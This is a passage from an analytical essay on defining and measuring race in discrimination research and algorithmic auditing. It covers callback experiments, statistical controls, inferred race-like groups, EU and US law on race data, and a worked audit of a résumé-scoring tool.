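| Name | Address | Callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jamal | South | 6% |
| Jamal | North | 8% |
| Greg | South | 9% |
| Greg | North | 11% |

If race means the name alone, changing race from Black to white adds 3 points wherever the applicant lives. If race means the name and address together, "Black" is Jamal in the south and "white" is Greg in the north, so the change adds 5 points. An analyst who uses the wider definition has to leave out the other two résumés, Jamal in the north and Greg in the south, or add a rule for them.

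A rule works only if changing the detailed features and then summarising the result gives the same answer as changing the summary directly. Suppose the analyst counts an applicant as Black if they have either a Black-sounding name or a southern address. Applicants counted as Black then have callback rates of 6%, 8% or 9%, depending on their name and address, so there is no single answer to what would happen if Greg from the north were Black. Total cholesterol has the same problem, because some kinds of cholesterol are much worse for the heart than others. Evidence about how employers behave, such as these callback rates, can therefore count against a definition of race.

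But the model often gives no basis for choosing between two definitions that both work. Another employer ignores names and calls back 6% of southerners and 8% of northerners. Race has no effect on this employer's callbacks if it is defined as the name alone, but an effect of 2 percentage points if it is defined as the name and the address. Hu's thick constructivism would presumably favour the wider definition. To use the model, both sides have to state what they count as race, which is an advance on a diagram with an unexplained point marked "race".

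### What should the analyst hold fixed?

Rose accepts that race is socially constructed and asks what researchers should do differently. Rose advises them to measure perceived race and to be careful with controls, because people who match on every other recorded trait may also seem racially more alike. Rose illustrates this with data on 1,905 Black and white workers from a survey that began in 1997. Interviewers had noted the workers' skin shade, and listeners had guessed their race from recordings of their speech. The controls were sex, year of birth, region, education and aptitude test scores.

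| Average difference between Black and white workers | No controls | All controls |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | About 25% | About 5% |
| Share of listeners who thought the speaker was Black | 28 points | 11 points |
| Skin shade, on a scale of 10 | 4.3 | 4.1 |

In the top row, controlling for education and skills reduces the wage gap by about four-fifths. But the controls also left Rose comparing Black and white workers who sounded much more alike. If employers judged race entirely by speech, education and skills would account for only about half of the gap. If they judged it by skin shade, the share would stay close to four-fifths. Nobody knows which cues these employers relied on, so the data do not show how much of the gap was due to discrimination.

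Researchers can sometimes avoid long lists of controls by deciding what ought to matter. Rose describes a study of the Florida Highway Patrol by Felipe Goncalves and Steven Mello, who compared drivers caught at the same speed and found that officers were less likely to reduce the penalty for minority drivers. The comparison relies on the moral assumption that only speed should affect the penalty, and not, for example, the driver's attitude. Most people would probably accept that assumption, but no statistical test could establish it.

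In an early workshop draft, *Discrimination, Causation, and Detecting Normative Phenomena*, Hu (2026) argues that telling researchers to hold "everything else" fixed is not enough for any attempt to measure discrimination as an effect of race. Some intermediate step always lies between an applicant's race and an employer's decision, such as how far the interviewer trusts the applicant. A researcher who held every such step fixed would find no effect, and even an openly racist employer would pass the test.

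A researcher running such a test has to choose which of the ways race affects an outcome to count. Hu imagines a company that hires people its employees recommend, in a society where most friendships are within one race. The company may appear to treat everyone equally if the researcher holds recommendations fixed, but it may appear to discriminate if the researcher counts unequal access to recommendations as one of the ways race affects hiring. Hu argues that researchers cannot tell from the data which result is right, because the answer depends partly on which racial inequalities people think employers are responsible for.

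Hu worries that the experts who build the models will settle such moral questions without anyone noticing. Greiner is more hopeful because he thinks judges and ordinary people can discuss the important choices as intelligently as statisticians can. That seems possible when the choice is as plain as whether to count recommendations, but much less likely when it concerns one of dozens of controls in a regression.

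Hu's argument matters less for the résumé experiment. Employers more often called back applicants with names like Greg and Emily. That finding doesn't depend on anyone's view of justice, and hardly anyone believes the employers were entitled to favor those applicants. People do disagree about recommendations and addresses, so a single figure for "the effect of race" in those cases depends on which side the analyst took.

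## Should systems keep racial categories, drop them or replace them?

To test whether an employer favors white applicants over Black ones, someone has to sort the applicants or their names by race. Benthall and Haynes think designers therefore face a dilemma. A system that ignores race will learn from an unequal society and reproduce its inequalities, which nobody can measure without race data. But a system that records race reifies it, making it look natural.

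The evidence that racial data are needed to detect discrimination is stronger than the evidence that collecting them entrenches racial categories. Obermeyer and colleagues could show that a hospital algorithm passed over sick Black patients only because the hospital had recorded its patients' race. Benthall and Haynes point out that American civil rights laws adopted the categories that segregation laws had used, and that the census kept counting people by them, partly to enforce the new laws. This history shows how the categories stayed in official use, but not how much a question on a form changes what people believe about race.

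| Option | What an auditor could detect | Main cost | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No race data | Rules that mention race openly | Unequal results stay hidden | Advocates of "colorblind" government |
| One self-reported race | Gaps between broad groups | Some people won't answer, and others may see them differently | Most surveys and audits |
| Several measures, with a note of who assigned each | Which kind of race a gap follows | More sensitive data, and more results to choose from | Hanna and colleagues |
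| Groups that a program infers from segregation | Divisions that no form lists | Needs data on looks, class and origin | Benthall and Haynes |

### Deciding and auditing

A system bases its decisions on race if a person's race changes their result, as it did in the old kidney formula. An auditor compares results across groups afterwards, using a file of people's race that the system never reads. The lender in the divided city could score applicants by address alone and still keep such a file without changing anyone's score.

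Enforcing even a ban on using race in decisions may require race data. In August 2025, two years after the Supreme Court ended race-conscious university admissions, President Trump told the Education Department to collect more admissions data by race to check that universities were complying.

The distinction becomes less clear when someone acts on an audit. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, imagine an employer who finds that a screening model selects white applicants much more often than Black ones, and therefore retrains it or picks another. Race then influences which model the employer uses, even though no applicant's race enters their score.

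American courts might object to an employer retraining a model to reduce racial disparities. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had scored higher as a group than Black candidates. The city feared a disparate impact claim, but the Supreme Court held that it had discriminated against the firefighters who sued, most of whom were white. Banks and colleagues think the same reasoning could apply to the employer. They add that the ruling may be narrower, because the candidates had studied for months and already taken the exam. A narrow reading would leave more room for an employer to compare models before scoring any real applicants, since no one would lose a result.

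### The case for race-blindness

In a 2007 case about school integration, Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race. On this view, institutions should judge people as individuals, whichever group would gain from an exception. Under the rival view, anti-subordination, racial classifications are wrong if they deepen a hierarchy but acceptable if they reduce it. Supporters of race-blindness can reply that officials would have to decide which classifications deepen a hierarchy and which reduce it, and that even judges disagree about this, as they did over Hawaii's voting law.

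Race data can also outlast the purpose they were collected for. Benthall and Haynes, who do not favour race-blindness, accept that data gathered for anti-racist reasons can always be put to racist use. In 1942 the US Census Bureau helped the army plan the removal of Japanese Americans to camps by giving it neighbourhood counts of where they lived.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American employment discrimination law, wants to extend race-blindness to data collection. Since 1966 it has required larger employers to report each year how many workers of each race and sex they have in ten broad job categories. In July 2026 its members voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports. Olson and Savage (2026), in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, quote its chair, Andrea Lucas, as saying the requirement "may promote racial stereotyping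 at work" and encourage employers to discriminate. The agency also argues in the proposal that it doesn't need the data to enforce the law, according to Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the commission, voted against the proposal and said it would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The EEOC has used the reports to set priorities and inform some investigations.

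Lucas has a point, since a company that must report its racial make-up has a motive to hire with those figures in mind. But if the reports ended, employers could still count their own staff by race, while the regulator and the public would lose information they might use to check on employers.

Such checks may still be needed as predictions improve. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against test and diploma requirements that disproportionately excluded Black workers without sufficient justification. Removing such requirements could make hiring both fairer and more accurate. Banks and colleagues warn that AI may bring fairness and accuracy into conflict, because a model that picks up more of society's inequality can become more accurate while its racial gaps grow. A race-blind organisation would lack the figures to detect this. Race-blindness is therefore easier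 to defend as a rule for deciding about individuals than as a reason not to measure the results.

### Keeping a record of who assigned each label

An organisation that collects race data can at least record where the data came from. Benthall and Haynes want every race label to come with a note of who assigned it, when and in what circumstances, because they see a label as the record of an event, not the truth about a person. Hanna and colleagues want researchers to choose among the several dimensions of race instead of relying on a single race column.

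For the man from Broward County, the sheriff's entry might read "Black, chosen by a booking officer from a list of six, based on appearance". If he later applied for a job, another entry might read "Black and Haitian, his own answer, on a form that allowed several", and neither entry would replace the other. Such notes take very little effort to record, and they would have resolved most of the questions about ProPublica's labels.

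Collecting several measures of race means asking people more questions about a sensitive subject, and a leak would reveal more about them. An analyst also has more results to choose from. With seven groups, each measure gives 21 pairwise comparisons, so three measures give 63. If a system treated everyone alike, about three of the 63 would still look statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The analyst should therefore name the measure and the comparison before looking at the data.

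### Finding groups without racial categories

As a third option, Benthall and Haynes propose that a program look for segregated groups directly and that a system then treat those groups alike, because in their account segregation does much to sustain racial categories.

Sociologists often measure segregation with the dissimilarity index:

D = ½ × Σ |*w<sub>i</sub>* / *W* − *b<sub>i</sub>* / *B*|, summed over every neighbourhood *i*

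Here *w<sub>i</sub>* and *b<sub>i</sub>* are the numbers of white and Black residents in a neighbourhood, and *W* and *B* are the totals for the city. The index runs from 0, when both groups are spread in the same way, to 1, when they share no neighbourhood. In the divided city, where 80% of Black borrowers live in the south and 80% of white borrowers in the north:

D = ½ × (|0.2 − 0.8| + |0.8 − 0.2|) = 0.6

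So 60% of one group would have to move for the two to be spread alike.

The index requires race labels, which Benthall and Haynes want to avoid. They turn to unsupervised learning, in which a program looks for patterns without any labels to copy:

1. Record yes-or-no facts about each person's looks, class and national origin, since these are what lead people to assign a race.
2. Combine the facts for everyone in a neighbourhood into a profile.
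3. Use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of facts on which the neighbourhoods differ most.
4. Score each person with those weights, and put everyone above a cut-off in one group.
5. Use that group in place of race in a fairness measure.

Take four invented neighbourhoods of equal size:

| Neighbourhood | Dark skin | Low income | Parent born abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
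| 2 | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| 3 | 80% | 60% | 30% |
| 4 | 90% | 70% | 20% |

The analysis gives dark skin a weight of 0.86, low income 0.50 and a parent born abroad −0.02. The last weight is close to zero because immigrants' children live in all four neighbourhoods in similar numbers. The cut-off determines who is in the group.

| Person (parents born locally) | Score | Cut-off 0.4 | Cut-off 0.7 | Cut-off 1.0 |
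|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark skin, low income | 1.36 | In | In | In |
| Dark skin, higher income | 0.86 | In | In | Out |
| Light skin, low income | 0.50 | In | Out | Out |
| Light skin, higher income | 0 | Out | Out | Out |

The groups would fit the local population and could change with it, so a Brazilian city would not have to use American categories. But someone would still have to choose the facts and the cut-off. A person or a program would also have to judge skin colour, perhaps from photographs, which is again a form of ascription.

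A second version looks for segregation in social networks. It adds up the facts for each pair of connected people and finds the mix on which the pairs differ most. The assortativity coefficient then measures how far people keep to their own group:

r = (share of ties within groups − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

This has the same form as kappa. With two equal groups and 80% of friendships between members of the same group, r is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

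The network method could easily miss a small minority. If 10% of people share a trait and befriend only one another, the number of people with the trait in each pair of friends has a variance of 4 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. For a trait that half the population has and that plays no part in friendship, the variance is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the analysis would give more weight to the irrelevant trait.

Benthall and Haynes had not built or tested either version. They suggest comparing the inferred groups with people's recorded race, which would require collecting race labels at least once. They say a mismatch could show that the method fails to address racial inequality, or it could reveal an unrecognised form of discrimination. Deciding between these explanations would require separate evidence of how people treat the new group.

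### Are race-like groups a good substitute?

Hanna and colleagues agree with Benthall and Haynes about the problem but not the solution. They object that race has power in the world whatever a database calls it, so replacing it with race-like groups "sidesteps the problem". This objection seems decisive for audits. With a cut-off of 1.0, a Black lawyer with a good income falls outside the disadvantaged group. If landlords turn her away because she is Black, the audit counts her rejection in the non-disadvantaged group.

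They also doubt that groups drawn from housing patterns would make sense in courts, schools or workplaces, where race operates differently. The network version partly answers this objection, but a hiring tool may not sort people by their friendships either.

Their third worry is that people will read race-like groups as race, just as customers of DNA-testing companies read ancestry as race despite geneticists' warnings. People probably would, because the method starts from looks, class and origin. But they can misread a skin-tone scale in the same way, and the danger is more a reason to describe the groups carefully than a reason not to look for them.

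Hanna and colleagues also ask whether some classification should happen at all. They cite J. Khadijah Abdurahman, who argues that researchers should reject putting human beings in cages instead of debating how COMPAS, a risk tool, generates its protected groups. This argument is about whether to use COMPAS, so it gives little help to someone choosing categories for a system that will run anyway.

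Searching for unnamed divisions looks more useful as an addition to race data than as a replacement. Banks and colleagues cite a warning by Janneke Gerards and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius that algorithms can form new groups from details such as people's web browser or apartment number. The search might reveal these groups, which a race column would not. Whether the law should protect them is a separate question, because people who share a browser have no history of subordination as a group.

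### What European law allows

The EU's data protection law of 2016 generally forbids organisations from processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, with exceptions such as explicit consent. The EU states in the preamble that using the term "racial origin" does not imply acceptance of theories of separate human races. The law therefore fits the idea of social race, because it protects people from what others may do with a racial label without accepting that biological races exist.

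The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, bans systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as their faces, to infer their race. The current text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts the labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets and some police work. A shop could not use a camera that guesses each customer's race, but a researcher could probably still label lawfully obtained photographs, as Kärkkäinen and Joo did. The wording implies that a machine can deduce race from a body, which is hard to reconcile with the older preamble. The ban makes more sense as a ban on guessing observed race.

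The rules on audits became looser in July 2026. The AI Act had allowed only the developers of high-risk systems, a class that includes hiring tools, to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to developers and users of other AI. They may use race data only where strictly necessary, and must meet several conditions:

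- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The organisation limits reuse, replaces names with codes, and controls and documents access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed race data.

The regulation does not specify who must assign a person's race, so an auditor could apparently use either self-identification or observed race. The condition about other parties may rule out the arrangement that Xin and colleagues suggested for insurers, in which a trusted third party holds people's answers.

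Organisations that gained the permission in 2026 have no new duty to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have such a duty, but the same regulation postponed many of the high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The permission already applies so that developers can prepare.

### What American law allows

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that public and private universities can't base admissions decisions on the race an applicant selects on a form. It objected partly to the categories, since "Asian" combines South and East Asians and "Hispanic" seemed arbitrary. But it let universities consider what applicants write about how race has affected their lives. This treats race as part of a person's experience, which is fairly close to social race. The ruling covers only admissions decisions, so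 universities can still count the students they admitted by race.

President Trump's 2025 order against disparate impact claims also told agencies to reconsider pending cases and settlements that relied on them, and to explore overriding state laws. In June 2026 the Justice Department announced its opinion that the EEOC's guidelines on such claims were unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. A second opinion, three days after the first, concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main law against discrimination in lending, does not allow disparate impact claims. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw the EEOC's decades-old hiring guidelines has gone to the White House for review.

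The opinions do not bind the courts. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that workers can still bring private claims and claims under state law. Banks and colleagues nevertheless fear that the Supreme Court is moving the same way. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, the Court narrowed when voting law calls for an additional majority-Black district and focused on present-day intentional discrimination. Five weeks later, a majority referred to "our colorblind Constitution". On this approach, race matters legally only when someone deliberately classifies people by it, so the law would not treat the race-blind lender's decisions in the divided city as racial.

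Mortgage lenders, unlike most other lenders, have to ask applicants about race. The rules rely on self-identification, but they have long required lenders to judge by appearance or surname when someone applying in person declines to answer. One column can therefore mix race as applicants report it with race as lenders infer it. After the June opinion, other lenders have less reason to fear a federal case over unequal results.

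Federal agencies are abandoning comparisons of outcomes by race, but New York City requires them for automated hiring tools. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor calculates the tool's selection rate for each race and sex and divides it by the rate for the group selected most often. The employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no minimum ratio. Auditors may not infer missing demographic data from names and addresses, so in practice the law relies mostly on self-identification. Its race categories come from the federal form that the EEOC proposes to abolish, so the city may soon need to define its own.

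### One hiring tool

Suppose a company in New York, with a branch in Dublin, buys a program that scores résumés and invites the highest-scoring applicants to a recorded video interview. The company needs different data for each question it wants to answer.

| Question | What to collect | From whom | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the program select some groups more often? | Self-identified race, with several answers allowed | Applicants, on a voluntary form that recruiters never see | Until the audit is done and the time for complaints has passed |
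| Does it react to names? | The race people associate with each name | A survey panel | As long as useful, since it describes no applicant |
| Do interviewers favour people who look white? | Observed race | Viewers who watch a sample of the recordings | Until the study ends |
| Does the program divide people in ways nobody listed? | Nothing new | The program's existing inputs and scores | No longer than the applications themselves |

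The man from Broward County applies in New York, ticks "Black" and writes in "Haitian". The city's audit counts him as Black, while the company keeps both answers in its own records. Of 1,000 applicants, 850 fill in the form.

| Self-identified race | Applicants | Selected | Rate | Ratio to the highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 400 | 120 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Asian | 100 | 28 | 28% | 0.93 |
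| Hispanic | 150 | 39 | 26% | 0.87 |
| Black | 200 | 36 | 18% | 0.60 |
| No answer | 150 | 36 | 24% | Not compared |

The gap in selection rates between white and Black applicants is 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7. The federal guidelines that the EEOC wants to withdraw treat a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 as a warning sign. The missing answers could reverse the gap. If every selected person who skipped the form were Black and every rejected one white, the Black rate would be 30.5% and the white rate 23.3%. Nothing suggests such an unusual pattern, but the company should report how many people did not answer.

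Next, the company runs copies of the same résumés through the program with different names. The scores do not change, so names are not the cause. It then finds that the program lowers scores for employment gaps, which are more common among its Black applicants. If such gaps do not predict job performance, the company can remove them from the scoring for that reason alone, without choosing a model by its racial results. Doing so would be safer if the company had discovered the problem before scoring anyone.

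If the gaps do predict performance, the company would still have to justify using them in a disparate impact case. Even then, a rejected applicant could still win by showing that an equally suitable method would exclude fewer Black people. The company could look for such a method itself, for example by testing whether a short work sample predicts performance as well as the gaps do.

In Dublin, the company should have people rather than software judge race from the recordings, because the EU's ban might cover software that infers race from individual faces. It also has to show that it could not do the audit without race data, and delete the answers once it has corrected the bias. It can keep the anonymous totals, with a note of who asked the question, when, and which answers the form allowed. Next year's auditor will need that note to tell whether a change in the results came from the program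 or the form.
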